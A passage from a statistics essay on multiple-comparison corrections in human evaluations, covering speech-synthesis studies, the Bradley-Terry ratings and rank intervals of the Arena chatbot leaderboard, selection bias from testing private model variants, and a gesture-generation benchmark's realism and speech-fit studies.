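The main finding would probably remain significant after correction for the larger family. Dasheng AudioGen beat the pipeline on overall quality in all four categories with speech, with d_z above 0.85 each time. An effect of that size is just about enough to meet the strictest threshold in a family of 42 tests, and Holm's method would relax the threshold after rejecting the hypotheses with smaller p-values.

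The comparison with real recordings depends more on how many tests are corrected together. Over all categories combined, the recordings scored higher on quality than Dasheng AudioGen, with a d_z of 0.54, which would give a p-value of about 0.026 in a paired t-test. In a family of three, this is the largest p-value, so Holm's method compares it with 0.05 and the difference is significant. In a family of 48, several tests would have larger p-values, so the threshold for this one would be below 0.01. The stricter correction would leave Dasheng AudioGen "not significantly different" from real recordings, which sounds like a better result for the system.

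*BanglaBox* (2026), which presents a speech synthesizer for Bangla, instead treats each rating scale as a separate family of tests. It compares the new system with five others on three scales and applies the Bonferroni correction to the five tests on each scale, for a threshold of 0.01. It can leave out the ten pairs among the other five systems because its research question is only how the new system compares with the rest. A single family covering all three scales would have had 15 tests and a threshold of 0.0033.

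*An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (2026), which measures recordings instead of collecting ratings, uses a much larger family. It applies Holm's method to about 260 tests for each combination of speaker and system, so the smallest p-value must be about 0.0002 or less to be significant. It also repeats an earlier study's analysis of eight systems for comparison, testing each system against its own reference recordings and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The paper notes that the procedure has no effect in this analysis because each family contains a single p-value. If the eight tests for one measurement formed a family, the threshold for the smallest p-value would fall from 0.05 to 0.00625.

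## Chatbot leaderboards, and rankings built from head-to-head votes

Chatbot leaderboards have far more pairs to compare than the Blizzard Challenge. The best-known one began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs, and had 9,241,799 votes. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100, and its win rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In practice, many pairs have never been compared, because the platform retires old models. Arena therefore fits a statistical model that puts all the chatbots on one scale.

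A user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, then picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they collect votes instead of scores because thousands of users would not apply the same grading standards. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. Because users write their own prompts and cast fewer than three votes each on average, clustering is probably a smaller problem here than in the studies of poems.

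### The Bradley-Terry model

The platform uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each chatbot m has a strength ξₘ, and the probability that it beats another chatbot, m′, is

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₘ′ − ξₘ))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the platform counts a tie as half a win for each side, much as the gesture organizers did.

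The published ratings use the chess scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. (Huang and colleagues describe the rating as 400 times ξ plus a constant, which would make 400 points worth odds of only 2.7 to 1. The published intervals fit the chess scale. For a model with 4,273 votes, it implies an interval of about ±10 points, as published, and the other reading implies ±24.)

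| Rating gap | Expected win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points. With that lead, users who saw both should prefer Carbon 51% of the time. A direct test would need about 19,000 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

At first the platform used Elo ratings, which chess organizations update after every game:

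new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. The order of the games affects the final ratings. If two models start at 1,000 with K = 32 and each wins once, the one that won first ends at 998.5 and the other at 1,001.5. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but not for a fixed chatbot. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that started the platform, reports that the ratings varied considerably. The group tried adjusting K, then settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order has no effect. A recent benchmark for gesture generation has adopted the same kind of rating.

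### Three chatbots on one scale

Suppose users cast 1,000 votes on each pair of three chatbots, X, Y and Z. X beats Y in 600 votes, and Y beats Z in 600. Each result corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a rating gap of about 70 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, gaps add and odds multiply, so X should beat Z with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

If X beats Z in 692 votes, two rating gaps reproduce all three win rates. If X wins only 620, no ratings can reproduce all three, so the fitted ratings only approximate them. The best fit makes each chatbot's expected total number of wins equal its actual total. With 620 wins for X over Z, this fit puts X 52 points ahead of Y, and Y 52 points ahead of Z.

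| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X over Y | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Y over Z | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| X over Z | 62.0% | 64.6% |

The model fits three win rates with two free gaps between ratings, which leaves one degree of freedom for checking the fit. A chi-squared test gives 8.2 (p = 0.004), so the model does not describe these votes well. Readers cannot detect this poor fit from the three ratings alone.

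A cycle is a worse problem for the model. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with 60% of the votes, every chatbot wins half its games, so the model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 60%.

In return for this risk, the model requires far fewer estimates. Only differences between strengths matter, so k chatbots have k − 1 free parameters instead of k(k − 1)/2 separate win rates. For 427 chatbots, that is 426 parameters instead of 90,951 win rates. Each chatbot's rating is based on about 43,000 votes on average, and the model can compare two chatbots that were never paired by using their shared opponents.

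Ranking chatbots this way requires assuming that one number describes a chatbot's quality for every prompt and every user. Chiang and colleagues' data show that this can be far from true. They compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on movie recommendations. The gap between their ratings is therefore an average over whatever users happened to ask.

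Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. These standard errors measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings. In the three-chatbot example, they would correctly describe the uncertainty in the 52-point gaps but would not show that the model overstates X's advantage over Z. Chiang and colleagues also derive a score that allows for cycles, by averaging the log-odds along every chain of pairs that leads to a chatbot. This score avoids the false assumption, but no single list of scores can display a cycle.

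Some violations are easy to correct by adding terms to the model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform adds terms for the style of the answers. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. It found that users in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and answers from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias.

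### Ranks from intervals that hold for all models at once

A chatbot's rank depends on the ratings of all the others, so an error in any one of them can change it. Chiang and colleagues therefore start from a region that contains all the true scores at once with 95% probability. They take each chatbot's interval from that region and give it a rank of

1 + the number of chatbots whose lower limit is above its upper limit

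If every interval covers its true score, each chatbot counted in this formula really is better, so a chatbot's rank can be too good but never too bad. With 95% probability, the ranking places no chatbot too low. Swapping the upper and lower limits in the formula gives the opposite guarantee, that no chatbot is placed too high.

Ordinary 95% intervals don't give a 95% chance that all the chatbots' true scores are covered at once. In Chiang and colleagues' simulations, each interval covered its chatbot's true score about 95% of the time, regardless of the number of chatbots, so with 50 chatbots an average of about 2.5 intervals would miss the true score.

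Suppose the top two of 50 chatbots, G and H, have ratings of 1,320 and 1,300, each with a standard error of 4 points. Their ordinary 95% intervals are 1,312 to 1,328 and 1,292 to 1,308. These do not overlap, so H ranks second. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 intervals, each interval extends 3.29 standard errors on either side of the rating instead of 1.96, which gives 1,307 to 1,333 for G and 1,287 to 1,313 for H. These overlap, so G and H share first place.

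The size of gap that separates two such chatbots depends heavily on the method:

| Method, with 50 chatbots | Gap needed, in points |
| --- | --- |
| One uncorrected test of the difference | 11.1 |
| Ordinary 95% intervals that do not overlap | 15.7 |
| Test of the difference, Bonferroni over 1,225 pairs | 23.2 |
| Bonferroni intervals that do not overlap | 26.3 |
| Intervals from a chi-squared region | 65.2 |

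The tests assume that the errors in the two ratings are independent. The last row shows the founding paper's method, which uses the region within a fixed statistical distance of the estimates. With 50 chatbots, that region extends √66.3, or 8.1, standard errors in each direction along each chatbot's own axis. It covers every possible combination of scores, which is much more than a ranking needs. Chiang and colleagues concede that the correction makes the intervals conservative, and they plot the ratings both with and without it. If the only question is whether G is really the best, a single test of the winner against the runner-up is enough under certain conditions.

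### How the leaderboard ranks models in late 2026

In November 2025, LMArena announced its current ranking rule, which gives each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of ratings, with no ties. The rank spread is a range of possible ranks, like those in the translation example. For the spread, one model counts as better than another only if its whole interval is above the other's, as in the founding paper's formula.

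A leaderboard that Arena published in the fall of 2026 began as follows:

| Raw rank | Developer | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

The model in fourth place has an interval from 1,501 to 1,513. Only the two Google models have lower limits above 1,513, so its best possible rank is third.

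LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which produced all the platform's vote-based leaderboards when it was released in December 2025, calculates a separate 95% interval for each model. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, with no correction for multiple comparisons, so the rank spreads lack the founding paper's guarantee. With 427 models, Bonferroni intervals would be about twice as wide, and the leading model's rank spread would grow from 1–3 to roughly 1–10.

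The current rule is still stricter than an uncorrected test for any one pair. As with the gesture systems, two equally wide intervals overlap unless the difference has a p-value below about 0.006. For example, the rank spread of Meta's model starts at 1, although the model scores significantly below both Google models in uncorrected tests (p ≈ 0.01 for each). But a threshold of 0.006 is not strict enough for hundreds of models. If 30 of them were equally good, the rule would wrongly separate two or three of their 435 pairs on average.

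A raw rank can mean very little when votes are few. In a December 2025 table from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), one of the smaller ones, the first-place model had 179 votes, an interval of ±47 points and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in July 2025 the platform replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals much faster. The platform also began giving less weight to votes on pairs of models that were often matched, so that frequently shown models would not dominate the fit. The reweighting widened the intervals and produced more ties.

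### The best of 27 private variants

A developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and release the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes this practice. In the most extreme case it reports, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper argues that private testing benefited a handful of companies, which could choose their best score and withdraw the others.

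This process is a multiple-comparisons problem, even though nobody publishes a p-value. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and their measured ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The probability that one rating is less than z standard errors too high is Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. The probability that all 27 are is Φ(z)²⁷, which reaches 50% at z = 1.95. The highest rating therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.00 standard errors too high.

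| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The last two columns use a standard error of 347/√n points, which holds for n votes between evenly matched models with no ties. An excess of 22 points is larger than the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026.

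The best variant's 95% confidence interval doesn't account for its having been selected as the best. An interval lies entirely above the true rating when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. This happens to any given variant 2.5% of the time, but to the best of 27 with probability 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 49%. A Bonferroni correction would widen the interval to ±3.1 standard errors, but a reader can apply it only if the developer discloses the other 26 variants.

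*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table's figure for that case, 14 points, is close to Arena's, and accounting for ties would bring it closer because they reduce the standard error. Sampling error alone would produce a 50-point gain from 20 variants only if each had about 170 votes, far below the platform's minimum of 1,000.

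A spread that wide could instead come from variants that really differ in quality. Arena considers that a good reason to test them, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The top-scoring variant's lead over the average would then be partly real and partly luck. For example, if the true ratings of 27 variants vary as much as the sampling errors do, the top scorer lands about 2.8 standard errors above the average variant. Half of that lead is real, and the other half should disappear in a new test.

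Arena's other main argument is that the bias fades as new votes arrive after the release. That is correct, but how quickly it fades depends on the number of old and new votes. If they count equally, a lucky gain of 13 points from 3,000 private votes shrinks to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 30,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias immediately.

Arena also disputed the paper's claim that submitting the same model twice gave substantially different scores. The two ratings were 1,069 and 1,054, with intervals of roughly ±20 to ±27, so the gap is well within sampling error. But a developer who keeps the higher of two scores exploits this same error.

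On access, Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that larger labs test more because they build more models. Equal access makes the contest fairer but doesn't make the scores more accurate. A developer that tests one variant still competes with the best of another developer's 27.

A separate problem with Llama 4 was that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference." Collecting new votes on the leaderboard version would not have helped, because people would still not have been rating the released model.

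Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants. If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical.

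### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effects, and fitted the ratings again without them. The refit confirms every change they report, although removing fewer votes might sometimes also change the leader.

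| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In an older set of Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both of those votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

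Upsets have the most influence because a vote affects the fit in proportion to how far the result is from the expected one. A loss to an equal opponent counts 0.5, and a loss that had a 5% probability counts 0.95. But for a model with 5,000 votes, removing two of these unlikely losses raises the rating by only about a quarter of a point, while the standard error is about 5 points. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been practically tied. The result is a good reason not to take a raw rank seriously, but ordinary confidence intervals would already have shown the tie.

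Even with intervals, a ranking can depend on a few votes. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards on which a model was the sole leader according to its interval until they removed a small share of the votes. Suppose one model beats another by 5,098 votes to 4,902. The lead is just significant (p = 0.05), yet removing 197 of the winner's votes, or 2% of the total, reverses it. With a million votes, removing about 2,000 of the winner's, or 0.2% of the total, reverses a lead that is just significant.

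Whether this matters depends on why votes might be missing or wrong. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling, not for votes that are wrong in a consistent direction. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

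The platform's own filters affect far more votes than that. In July 2025, limiting repeated prompts removed about 10% of all votes. Removing votes need not distort the rankings if the removed votes favor no model, and the ranks hardly changed when Arena revised its filters in January 2026. But the published intervals are calculated only from the votes that remain after filtering, so they leave out any uncertainty about which votes belong in the data.

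MT-bench was much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. Its short list of models may also contribute. MT-bench ranks only six models, so the gaps between neighbors are likely to be wider, and Huang and colleagues found that closely rated models are the easiest to swap.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test to find careless or malicious voters. It compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and combines the resulting p-values. The platform checks each user at five random moments during the first 100 votes, so that users cannot time their behavior to avoid detection, and divides the significance level by five to correct for multiple comparisons. At a level of 0.1, the test caught 13 of 25 users whom the researchers had identified as anomalous and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Arena has removed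 statistically anomalous voters from its rankings since September 2025.

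## A 2025-2026 gesture benchmark that uses both designs

Head-to-head votes between systems work well for finding out which output people prefer, but poorly for judging whether gestures fit speech, because raters tend to favor whichever character moves more naturally. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different design for each question. Raters compare different systems on how human their motion looks, but to judge fit to speech, they compare each system's motion only with other motion from the same system.

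The benchmark team includes GENEA organizers and the developers of the systems under test. The paper appeared in November 2025, and its latest revision dates from April 2026. It covers six published systems and motion-capture recordings of real speakers. Each system's developers supplied its motion, and 647 raters cast about 16,000 votes. The team later added a seventh system and brought the total to 20,000 votes.

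### 19 of 325 pairs

Nagy and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on gesture generation from leading graphics and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. The 26 models form 325 pairs, and raters had directly compared only 19 of them, or just under 6%. Ten of those 19 comparisons were with weak baselines that came with a dataset. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the two papers did not even share a baseline.

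*Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of 24 models, found 19 direct comparisons among the 276 possible pairs. It attributed the small number mainly to the variety of datasets, since the models used 19 different ones. Comparing two systems usually requires retraining one of them on unfamiliar data, and the retrained version often produces worse motion than the original.

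A Bradley-Terry model can link systems through shared opponents, as it does for chatbots, but only if the votes come from comparable studies. These gesture studies asked different questions, used different rating scales and showed anything from stick figures to realistic bodies.

The new benchmark standardizes all of this. It uses BEAT2, a dataset of about 60 hours of speech and motion from 25 speakers, according to *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*. The researchers picked 108 test segments of 7 to 12 seconds, each containing only complete sentences, and animated every system on the same kind of character. They masked the face and cropped out the feet, because sliding feet would have distracted raters from the gestures.

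The benchmark fills in at most six of the 306 missing pairs, because only four of its six systems are among the 26 surveyed models.

### Realism, head to head and without sound

In the realism study, 336 raters watched pairs of silent videos and chose the one in which the character gestured more like a real person. They could mark their preference as clear or slight, or rate the two as equal. The ratings use the same chess rating scale as Arena's. The last column gives the ratings after the extension to 20,000 votes and comes from the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*.

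| Condition | Rating | Expected win rate against recordings | Rating after extension (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 1133 | | 1118 (1100 to 1136) |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 46% | 1084 (1071 to 1097) |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 44% | 1066 (1052 to 1080) |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 43% | 1064 (1049 to 1078) |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 41% | 1056 (1042 to 1070) |
| AMUSE | 824 | 14% | 818 (785 to 849) |
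| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 8% | 684 (641 to 723) |

ConvoFusion is 31 points behind the recordings, so its expected win rate against them is about 46%. This win rate is not quite the same as the share of raters who would prefer ConvoFusion, because the analysis counts a clear preference as two wins and a slight preference as one.

All seven ratings fell after the extension because adding a strong system lowers the other ratings when the average stays at 1,000. The gaps hardly changed. ConvoFusion is now 34 points behind the recordings instead of 31, and DiffuseStyleGesture is 434 behind instead of 432.

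Nagy and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that BEAT2 is saturated for realism, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems. The top four are close together, but their intervals all lie entirely below the interval for the recordings. The study can still detect differences among good systems. ConvoFusion is 28 points ahead of Semantic Gesticulator, which means winning only 54% of the time, but the uncorrected p-value for that gap is about 0.004 if the errors in the two ratings are independent.

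### Why the weakest systems have the widest intervals

DiffuseStyleGesture's interval is 82 points wide and AMUSE's is 64, while the others are between 26 and 36. The evaluation was adaptive, meaning the researchers stopped collecting votes on a pair once the votes showed a large difference. AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture lost so clearly that the researchers collected fewer votes on them, which made their intervals wider.

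The same number of votes also gives a less precise estimate of the rating gap when one side wins most of them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of the gap is proportional to 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes on the pair and p is the win rate. For two equal systems, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For DiffuseStyleGesture against the recordings, it is about 0.07, so the standard error would be almost twice as large for the same n.

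The wide intervals therefore don't mean that raters disagreed about these two systems. Narrowing them would also have wasted money, since AMUSE is more than 200 points behind the next system up. Stopping when one system is well ahead tends to exaggerate its lead, because some of that lead is luck, but luck cannot account for a gap this large.

### The same motion with different speech

The speech study had 311 raters, mostly different people from those in the other study, though the rules allowed people to join both. They watched two videos with identical motion, one with the speech that belonged to the motion and the other with a different segment by the same speaker. Raters were told on screen that only the speech differed and were asked in which video the movements fit the speech better. Nagy and colleagues call this audio mismatching.

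The 2022 challenge did the reverse, playing the same speech with two different motions from one system, so raters could still choose a clip because its motion looked better. The new design shows the same motion in both clips, so the motion's appearance cannot decide the vote. It also avoids the imbalance in the 2023 partner study, where motion made for the artificial conversations appeared only on the mismatched side.

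Swapping the audio could introduce its own bias, because some voices and sentences are more appealing than others. The researchers kept the speaker the same in both videos and used every segment equally often as the right audio and as the wrong one. An appealing sentence can therefore add noise to a system's score but not systematically raise it.

So some of the noise now comes from the speech instead of the motion, and it is unclear how much remains. The recordings scored about 74%, almost the same as natural motion in 2022, so there is no sign that the new task is easier for raters. However, the data and the scoring have both changed, so a proper check would require running both versions of the task on the same systems.

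Self-comparison also makes it easy to add systems, because the organizers can run this task for each one independently (GENEA, *About the Leaderboard*).

### How the votes become a score

The analysis counts clear preferences twice here too, and treats a tie as half a win and half a loss:

score = (2 × clear wins + slight wins + ties/2) / (2 × all clear votes + all slight votes + ties)

A win is a vote for the video with the right speech. Suppose 100 raters give 20 clear and 25 slight votes to the right speech, 13 clear and 22 slight votes to the wrong speech, and 20 ties. The score is (40 + 25 + 10)/(66 + 47 + 20) = 75/133, or 56.4%. Without the double weight for clear votes, it would be 55%. Chance is still 50%, but the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2022, when every vote had the same weight.

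The supplement describes the bootstrap behind the intervals as resampling single votes in the realism study and whole raters in the speech study, yet presents them as the same method. Resampling raters is better because each person cast about 25 votes. The choice makes little difference here because those votes were spread over seven conditions, with three or four in each. At the correlation of 0.03 used for readers of poems, resampling raters increases the standard error by only about 4%.

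Neither version accounts for differences between speech segments. If the votes were spread evenly, each segment received about ten votes per condition, and a correlation of 0.04 between votes on the same segment would widen the intervals by about 17%. This problem is much smaller than in the 2023 partner study.

Nagy and colleagues state that they did not correct the comparisons with chance for multiple testing. One version of their appendix describes bootstrap p-values for differences between systems, corrected by the Benjamini-Hochberg method. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* reports only intervals and mentions no correction.

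### Which scores are really at chance?

The paper reports about 74% for the recordings, 60% for DiffuseStyleGesture and HoloGest, and 57% for Semantic Gesticulator. The other three systems have intervals that include 50%. The supplement gives exact figures for the extended data:

| Condition | Fit to speech | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 73.9% | 71% to 76% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 60.9% | 58% to 64% |
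| HoloGest | 60.0% | 57% to 63% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 57.3% | 55% to 60% |
| AMUSE | 51.8% | 49% to 55% |
| ConvoFusion | 49.5% | 47% to 52% |
| RAG-Gesture | 49.1% | 46% to 52% |

The lack of correction doesn't matter for the tests against chance. Semantic Gesticulator has the lowest score of the three systems above chance, but it is still more than four standard errors above 50%, which is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for all seven tests. A correction also can't make the other three results significant.

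Nagy and colleagues describe ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture as performing at chance level, and the data support this fairly well. Both estimates are within one percentage point of 50%, and neither interval goes above 52%. If raters do notice a link between these systems' gestures and the speech, it probably puts the scores no more than 2 points above chance, compared with 24 points for the recordings. Showing that the scores are equivalent to chance would require an equivalence margin set in advance, which the paper does not have, but most readers would probably consider 2 points small.

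AMUSE's interval also includes 50%, so the paper groups it with the other two systems when it suggests that their output might be interchangeable with random gestures. But AMUSE differs from those two because its true score could be as high as 55%, about a fifth of the way from chance to the recordings. With a standard error of about 1.5 points, a system with a true score of 53% would reach significance only about half the time. The study therefore doesn't establish whether AMUSE responds to speech.

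The 2.3-point difference between AMUSE and ConvoFusion has a p-value of about 0.25, treating the scores as independent, so it isn't evidence that AMUSE is better either. The closest pair across the two groups of systems is Semantic Gesticulator and AMUSE, which are 5.5 points apart, with a p-value of about 0.006. In a correction covering all 28 pairs, including those with the system added later, that difference would easily pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It would be so near the threshold for Holm's method that intervals rounded to whole percentages can't settle whether it passes.

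The order within the bottom group should therefore carry little weight. *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026) uses the GENEA judgments to validate an automatic measure of how well gestures match speech. Its human ranking puts ConvoFusion above AMUSE, the opposite of the supplement's order. The automatic measure reproduces that ranking except that it swaps the last two systems, AMUSE and RAG-Gesture. The human scores of those two don't differ significantly, so their order is a poor test of the measure.

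### From last place to first

The two studies rank the six systems very differently. The table's last column shows how each system compared with recordings on fit to speech in its own paper, as Nagy and colleagues report it.

| System | Realism rank | Fit rank | Fit to speech in its own paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvoFusion | 1 | 5 | 2.97 against 3.53, out of 5 |
| RAG-Gesture | 2 | 6 | preferred to recordings 44.6% of the time |
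| HoloGest | 3 | 2 | 4.47 against 4.61, out of 5 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 4 | 3 | 0.41 against 0.37, for semantic accuracy |
| AMUSE | 5 | 4 | won 35% and lost 52% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 6 | 1 | about 4.1 against 4.2, out of 5 |

DiffuseStyleGesture ranks last on realism but first on fit to speech, while ConvoFusion drops from first to fifth. Sampling error does not explain either change, since ConvoFusion leads DiffuseStyleGesture by 400 points on realism and trails it by 11 on fit to speech. These results do not establish a general trade-off between the two measures, because HoloGest does well on both and the rank correlation across the six systems (−0.47, p = 0.27) could easily be due to chance.

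Nagy and colleagues report that five of the six systems were originally found to match speech nearly as well as recordings, or better. They attribute the difference from their own results to the old method, in which raters compared the motion of different systems and so gave credit for realism. None of the 26 surveyed papers controlled for this.

RAG-Gesture's figures fit that explanation well. In its own paper, raters preferred it to recordings 44.6% of the time. In the new realism study, where raters heard no speech, its expected win rate against recordings is 44%. The studies used different votes and scoring, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the original raters had mostly judged how the motion looked.

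RAG-Gesture is also the fairest case for comparing the benchmark's results with a system's original claim. It was originally trained on BEAT2, and its developers submitted the trained model unchanged. It retrieves example gestures that suit the meaning of the words. It had some opportunity to show this ability, because about 59% of the test segments contain at least one gesture with a specific meaning in the original recording.

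The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Semantic Gesticulator's developers removed the component that retrieves meaningful gestures, so its 57% is weak evidence of the semantic accuracy claimed for the full system. DiffuseStyleGesture's developers had to convert its motion to a new format, which may have made it look worse. A related version, DiffuseStyleGesture+, entered the 2023 challenge as system SF and had the second-best human-likeness rating of any artificial system. DiffuseStyleGesture's last place on realism may therefore be due more to the conversion than to the method.

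HoloGest's paper reported that it scored significantly higher than DiffuseStyleGesture on fit to speech, 4.47 to 3.91. In the benchmark, the two are nearly equal. The interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in DiffuseStyleGesture's favor to 3 points in HoloGest's, which rules out a large HoloGest advantage in these versions.

*RoboGesture* (2026), a paper on gestures for humanoid robots, still uses the older method. It had 100 people compare videos from five methods in pairs and asked which motion better matched the rhythm and the meaning of the speech. Each person cast 40 votes, so the study has plenty of data, but it is open to the same bias as the 2020 ratings.

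### A system level with the recordings

Seamless, a system added later, was trained on its developers' own dataset of conversations, without any data from BEAT2. Its realism rating was 1112, compared with 1118 for the recordings. It scored 75.1% on fit to speech, compared with 73.9% for the recordings.

*Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* calls the result a breakthrough and the fit scores nearly indistinguishable. As with the Turing tests, the absence of a significant difference isn't enough to show that the scores are that close. Seamless's fit interval runs from 71% to 79%, wider than the interval for the recordings. Recalculating from the two intervals puts the difference between about 4 points in the recordings' favor and 6 points in Seamless's. On realism, Seamless's expected win rate against the recordings is roughly between 45% and 53%. These ranges rule out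 a large deficit on either measure, so the claim holds up well.

A system can match the recordings without gesturing perfectly, because BEAT2's motion capture contains errors, especially in the fingers, and some of its speakers are not very expressive. The face was masked and the feet were out of view, so raters couldn't see some of the places where artificial motion tends to go wrong.

### Gestures that would suit any speech

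Audio mismatching measures whether a gesture fits its own speech better than it fits other speech. Nagy and colleagues point out that a system whose movements suited every sentence would score close to 50%, because raters would have no reason to prefer the right audio. GENEA's website calls the task a test of "motion specificity to speech", which is more accurate than calling it a test of appropriateness.

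This matters in practice because much human gesturing consists of simple beats that follow the rhythm of speech. Speech and movement both have rhythms at several levels, so the same beats can seem to fit many sentences. A gesture that shows the shape of an object is much easier to match to the right sentence. Nagy and colleagues therefore expect the test to be more sensitive to meaningful gestures than to rhythmic ones, although beats are so common that they may still influence the scores more.

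Raters' explanations suggest that they relied heavily on rhythm. After each vote that wasn't a tie, they ticked one or more reasons, and for every condition they chose rhythm and timing far more often than meaning, emphasis or emotion, whether they had picked the right speech or the wrong one. The scores are therefore mostly evidence about timing, and a system could score well without producing many meaningful gestures.

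For ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, a score near 50% means that raters couldn't tell which speech the motion belonged to, not that the gestures looked wrong. A developer who only needs a game character to move plausibly while talking might reasonably choose ConvoFusion over DiffuseStyleGesture. But the realism rating would be a poor guide for a character that has to point at the right object or stress the right word.

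## When to correct for multiple comparisons

The organizers of the gesture challenges corrected their between-system tests for multiple comparisons but not their tests against chance. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to make such corrections routinely. Part of the disagreement disappears when researchers state a claim specifically enough to make clear which tests it depends on.

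### Objections to routine correction

Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objects that a correction reduces false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also rejects what he calls the "universal null hypothesis", the assumption behind routine correction that chance is the first explanation to consider for any observation. Because science assumes that nature follows regular laws, he would rather researchers followed leads that may turn out to be wrong than missed important findings. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls this the clearest objection to correction and notes Rothman's influence as the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

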